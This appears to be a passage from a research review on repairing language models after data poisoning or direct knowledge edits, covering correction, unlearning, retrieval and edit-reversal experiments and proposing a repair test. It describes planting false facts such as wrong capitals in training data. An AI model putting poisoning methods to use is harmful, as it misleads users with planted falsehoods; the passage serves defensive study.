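Facts written directly into the weights are often less durable. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models and then fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 2 scored 93.2% on the new facts. LoRA fine-tuning on commonsense questions reduced this to 50.5%. But the losses varied widely. GPT-J's score on 100 MEMIT edits fell only from 99.1% to 98.0% after full fine-tuning. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that edited facts survive fine-tuning less well than a model's original knowledge, about 80% of which remained.

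Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because the method writes them in directions that existing knowledge barely uses. Later training can overwrite those directions without making the model worse at its new task. Ordinary training on false statements is not restricted to those directions, which may help explain why its effects last longer.

When an edit disappears, the original answer doesn't always return. One edit made the model answer that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia instead of Paris. After fine-tuning, the model answered "London". A test that only checks whether the false answer is gone would count this as a successful repair.

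### Correction and the guessing game

Tian and Rizoiu tested correction in two experiments with Qwen2.5-1.5B. False statements had replaced all the true statements about the affected capitals in the first experiment, and had appeared beside true ones in the second. Each experiment had three runs with 11 countries per run, and the models played Guess the Capital on 825 boards in total. Random choice would give 12.5% accuracy.

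| Poisoned models | False statements replaced true ones | False statements added beside true ones |
|---|---|---|
| True capital preferred after correction | 96.4–100% | 98.8% |
| Game accuracy before correction | 81.1–93.5% | 88.8% |
| Game accuracy after correction | 10.8% | 82.7% |
| Wrong choices that picked the false capital, after correction | 25 of 736 | 31 of 143 |

In the first experiment, the poisoned models passed the direct test after correction but could no longer play the game. Clean models that received the same correction scored 88.4%. The poisoned models had been choosing the true capital on most boards before correction, so the correction caused most of the decline. Tian and Rizoiu describe the result as correction restoring the fact but not the decisions built on it, which suggests instead that the false training had ruined the decisions and correction failed to repair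 them.

To separate the effect of the true statements from that of extra training, Tian and Rizoiu also gave both kinds of model an equal amount of replay. Let G be game accuracy, with P for a poisoned starting point and A for a clean one. The contrast is

Δ = (G_P,correction − G_P,replay) − (G_A,correction − G_A,replay).

The first bracket is the effect of correction on a poisoned model, compared with replay, and the second is the same effect on a clean model. A negative Δ means that correction harmed the poisoned model more than the clean one. In the three runs, Δ was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 percentage points.

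Rearranging the terms shows how far the poisoned models trailed the clean ones after each kind of training:

Δ = (G_P,correction − G_A,correction) − (G_P,replay − G_A,replay).

Averaged over the runs, the poisoned models were 77.6 points behind after correction (the first bracket, 10.8 − 88.4). Since Δ is −55.7, the second bracket must be about −21.9, so they were already about 22 points behind after replay.

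The run with a contrast of −27.3 looks different because much of the damage came from further training that didn't mention the affected capitals. Across all runs, corrected poisoned models scored at most 17.1% and corrected clean models scored at least 82.9%, so the gap after correction was at least 65.8 points in every run. In the −27.3 run, the gap after replay must therefore have been at least 65.8 − 27.3 = 38.5 points.

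### Errors that don't point to the false capital

The corrected models picked the false capitals on only 25 boards, while random choice would give about 103, which suggests that they were no longer using the false capitals. Their yes-or-no answers were almost uninformative, since they answered yes to 50.1% of the questions where yes was right and to 49.0% of those where it was wrong.

On the three questions per board that put the true and false capitals in the same group, the corrected poisoned models were right 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models.

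That is worse than chance. Since the models were right about half the time overall, they must have answered about 59% of the other four questions correctly. A model that had learned to reject any group containing the old false capital would do better than chance when the two capitals were in different groups and worse than chance when they were together, and it would rarely pick the false capital. This explanation is only a guess, but it could be checked against the recorded answers.

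The way the experiment assigned the false capitals may have contributed. They formed a cycle, in which each affected country received the capital of another. If France had received Berlin, for example, the model would have had to relearn Berlin as the capital of Germany instead of France, and make a similar change for every other country in the set. False claims on the web rarely form a cycle like this.

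### What remained after a successful correction

In the second experiment, correction lowered the poisoned models' game accuracy by only about six points. The contrasts between poisoned and clean models ranged from −3.6 to +30.9 points, so there was no consistent sign that correction harmed poisoned models more. The clean models were also less reliable in this experiment, with three of their six sets of results ending below 80% accuracy after further training.

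The direct test did not show all the differences between corrected poisoned models and corrected clean models. The poisoned models favoured the true capital by a median margin of about 4.5 to 5.1 log units, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 for the clean models. When prompted to use the false capital, the poisoned models chose it on 125 of 165 boards, while the clean models chose it on 72. The false fact was therefore easier to bring back in the poisoned models, even though they rarely stated it without such a prompt.

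In a small test of one corrected model, adding the true capital to the prompt raised its score from 43 of 55 boards to all 55. Adding an irrelevant fact raised it only to 44. This suggests that the model could still play the game and that its remaining errors came from failing to recall or use the fact.

### How far the collapse can be trusted

The collapse in the first experiment was large and appeared in all three runs, but in only one small model and one kind of fact. Tian and Rizoiu had planned to test three models on each of three kinds of fact: capitals, atomic numbers and US postal abbreviations. Six of the nine combinations failed before any poisoning because the clean models couldn't play the game well enough. In two of the other three, at least one clean model fell below 80% after correction. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and capitals, all three clean models did. Only Qwen2.5-1.5B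 with capitals had clean models that stayed competent throughout.

The results for the other combinations therefore provide little evidence about poisoning. In another test, a corrected Llama model and a truthfully trained one both gave invalid output on all 768 decision prompts. Practice on made-up symbolic tasks didn't help Gemma-2-9B-it either. After correction and practice together, it got 47 of 48 factual answers right but passed only 3 of 24 strict tests that required both the fact and a decision based on it, compared with 7 after correction alone. A clean model given the same correction and practice answered "A" to all 960 prompts.

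The two Qwen experiments differed in whether true statements stayed in the training data. They also used different assignments of false capitals, amounts of false text and replay text, any of which could account for part of the gap between 10.8% and 82.7%.

Even the competent clean models are an imperfect comparison, because they already knew the correct facts, while the poisoned models had to change 11 facts. The size of that change can't fully explain the collapse in game accuracy, since the original false training also changed 11 facts and left accuracy mostly intact. But changing the same facts twice might do more damage than changing them once. Researchers could test this by teaching a model one set of false capitals and then a second set. If its game accuracy also collapsed, the cause would be repeated change rather than anything specific to restoring the true facts.

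The experiment shows that a model can score almost perfectly on a direct test of repaired facts and still fail at a task that uses them. It also shows that the same correction can severely damage a poisoned model without harming a clean one. It doesn't show how often this happens, and the second experiment suggests it may not happen when the model has kept seeing true statements.

### Unlearning and retrieval

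Correction trains a model on true claims, while unlearning trains it to make the false text less likely. Fore, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Climate Misinformation in Large Language Models*, compared the two after fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on false claims about climate change. The two main forms of unlearning they tried were gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step so that the model's error on the false claims rises, and gradient difference, which also trains the model on text it should keep. They also tested retrieval, which puts relevant true claims in the prompt without changing the weights.

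GPT-4-Turbo then judged whether each answer to a climate question matched the true answer, contradicted it or did neither:

| Model | Matches the truth | Contradicts the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7% | 6.4% |
| After training on false claims | 31.4% | 41.6% |
| Retrieval of true claims | 59.4% | 22.7% |
| Fine-tuning on true claims | 59.2% | 17.6% |
| Gradient difference | 41.1% | 11.2% |
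| Gradient ascent | 24.2% | 44.9% |

Retrieval and fine-tuning on true claims restored the most correct answers, while gradient difference left the fewest answers that contradicted the truth. Gradient ascent alone did slightly worse than no repair. Fore and colleagues conclude that unlearning is the better way to reduce harmful output, but of the two unlearning methods in the table, this holds only for gradient difference. Nearly half of the answers after gradient difference neither matched nor contradicted the truth. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a false answer is than an unhelpful one.

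Fore and colleagues think unlearning worked because the model could still use what it had learned about the climate in its original training. If so, unlearning should restore a model's knowledge of France's capital more easily than its knowledge of the year an obscure company was founded. Their questions covered a wide range of climate claims, but the scores aren't broken down to show whether the model recovered on questions that follow from a corrected claim.

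To add correct data, a developer only needs to know which fact is wrong, but unlearning also requires finding the false text. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing unlearning methods get rapidly worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Retraining without the identified text wouldn't solve the problem either, because any false text the developer missed would still be in the data.

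In 2024, Sun and colleagues tested sparse updates. Every 500 training steps, they kept only the largest 15% of the changes to the weights and undid the rest. This nearly erased the false passages and barely affected the main task. In the later Outlandish study, keeping the largest 15% preserved the false passage, perhaps because it appeared in every batch and caused many of the largest changes. The method also has to run while the model is training on the false text, so it is closer to prevention than to repair.

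### Reversing a direct edit

A direct edit leaves a more recognisable mark on the weights. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, in order of strength:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

A ROME edit adds one such pattern, usually a strong one. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore removed the strongest few patterns from the edited matrix, without using the original weights or knowing which fact had changed. With the best setting for each model, this restored the original next word for 94% of edits in GPT-2 XL, 80% in GPT-J and Llama 3, and 63% in Qwen2.5. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing*, by contrast, describes weight edits as difficult to revert without the original model.

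Here too, removing the false answer was easier than restoring the true one. After the strongest 15 patterns were removed from Llama 3, about 6% of the prompts still produced the edited answer, and about 14% produced a different wrong answer. For example, one edit had changed the model's answer for the Canadian singer Doug Paisley's citizenship to Belgium. After the reversal, the model's answer was the United States.

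The method removes strong patterns regardless of their content, so it could also erase edits that a developer wants to keep. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reversed chosen edits while preserving others, and found that they could separate the edits when there weren't too many. Both methods will probably work less well on a fact learned from thousands of sentences, because ordinary training spreads its changes over many matrices.

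Youssef and colleagues checked the edited prompts and the model's performance on six general tasks, so their results can't show whether the answers that depend on a fact recovered along with it. *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) comes closer to testing this. It weakened false beliefs that a model relied on and strengthened true ones, which reduced wrong answers on tasks that included HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. But the model already made these mistakes, so there was no earlier, correct version to compare it with.

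### What a repair test should include

If a developer corrects a model that said Berlin was the capital of France, a test of the repair should start with the model's scores before the false training, after it, and after the correction. Without the second score, the collapse in Tian and Rizoiu's first experiment would look like damage that the correction had failed to undo.

The test also needs a clean model that receives the same correction, and both models need replay of equal length. Repeating the test with several training runs and more than one false capital would show whether the outcome depends on the particular run or capital used.

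The questions should cover more than the capital itself. Shi found that ordinary fine-tuning often teaches a model to state a fact but not to use it, and correction with plain statements might have the same weakness, so asking which river flows through the capital of France is especially useful. The tester should also ask for the capital of Germany, since correction may disturb what the model knows about Berlin. The model should write its own answer to each question, and the tester should record each wrong answer, because answering "Berlin" for the capital of France shows that the false fact is still there, while answering "London" does not.

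Finally, the tester should try to bring the false fact back, both with prompts that suggest Berlin and with further training on unrelated text. It would also help to leave some false facts uncorrected. Developers will rarely know every false fact a model has learned, so they need to know whether correcting the ones they have found makes the model more or less accurate on the others.
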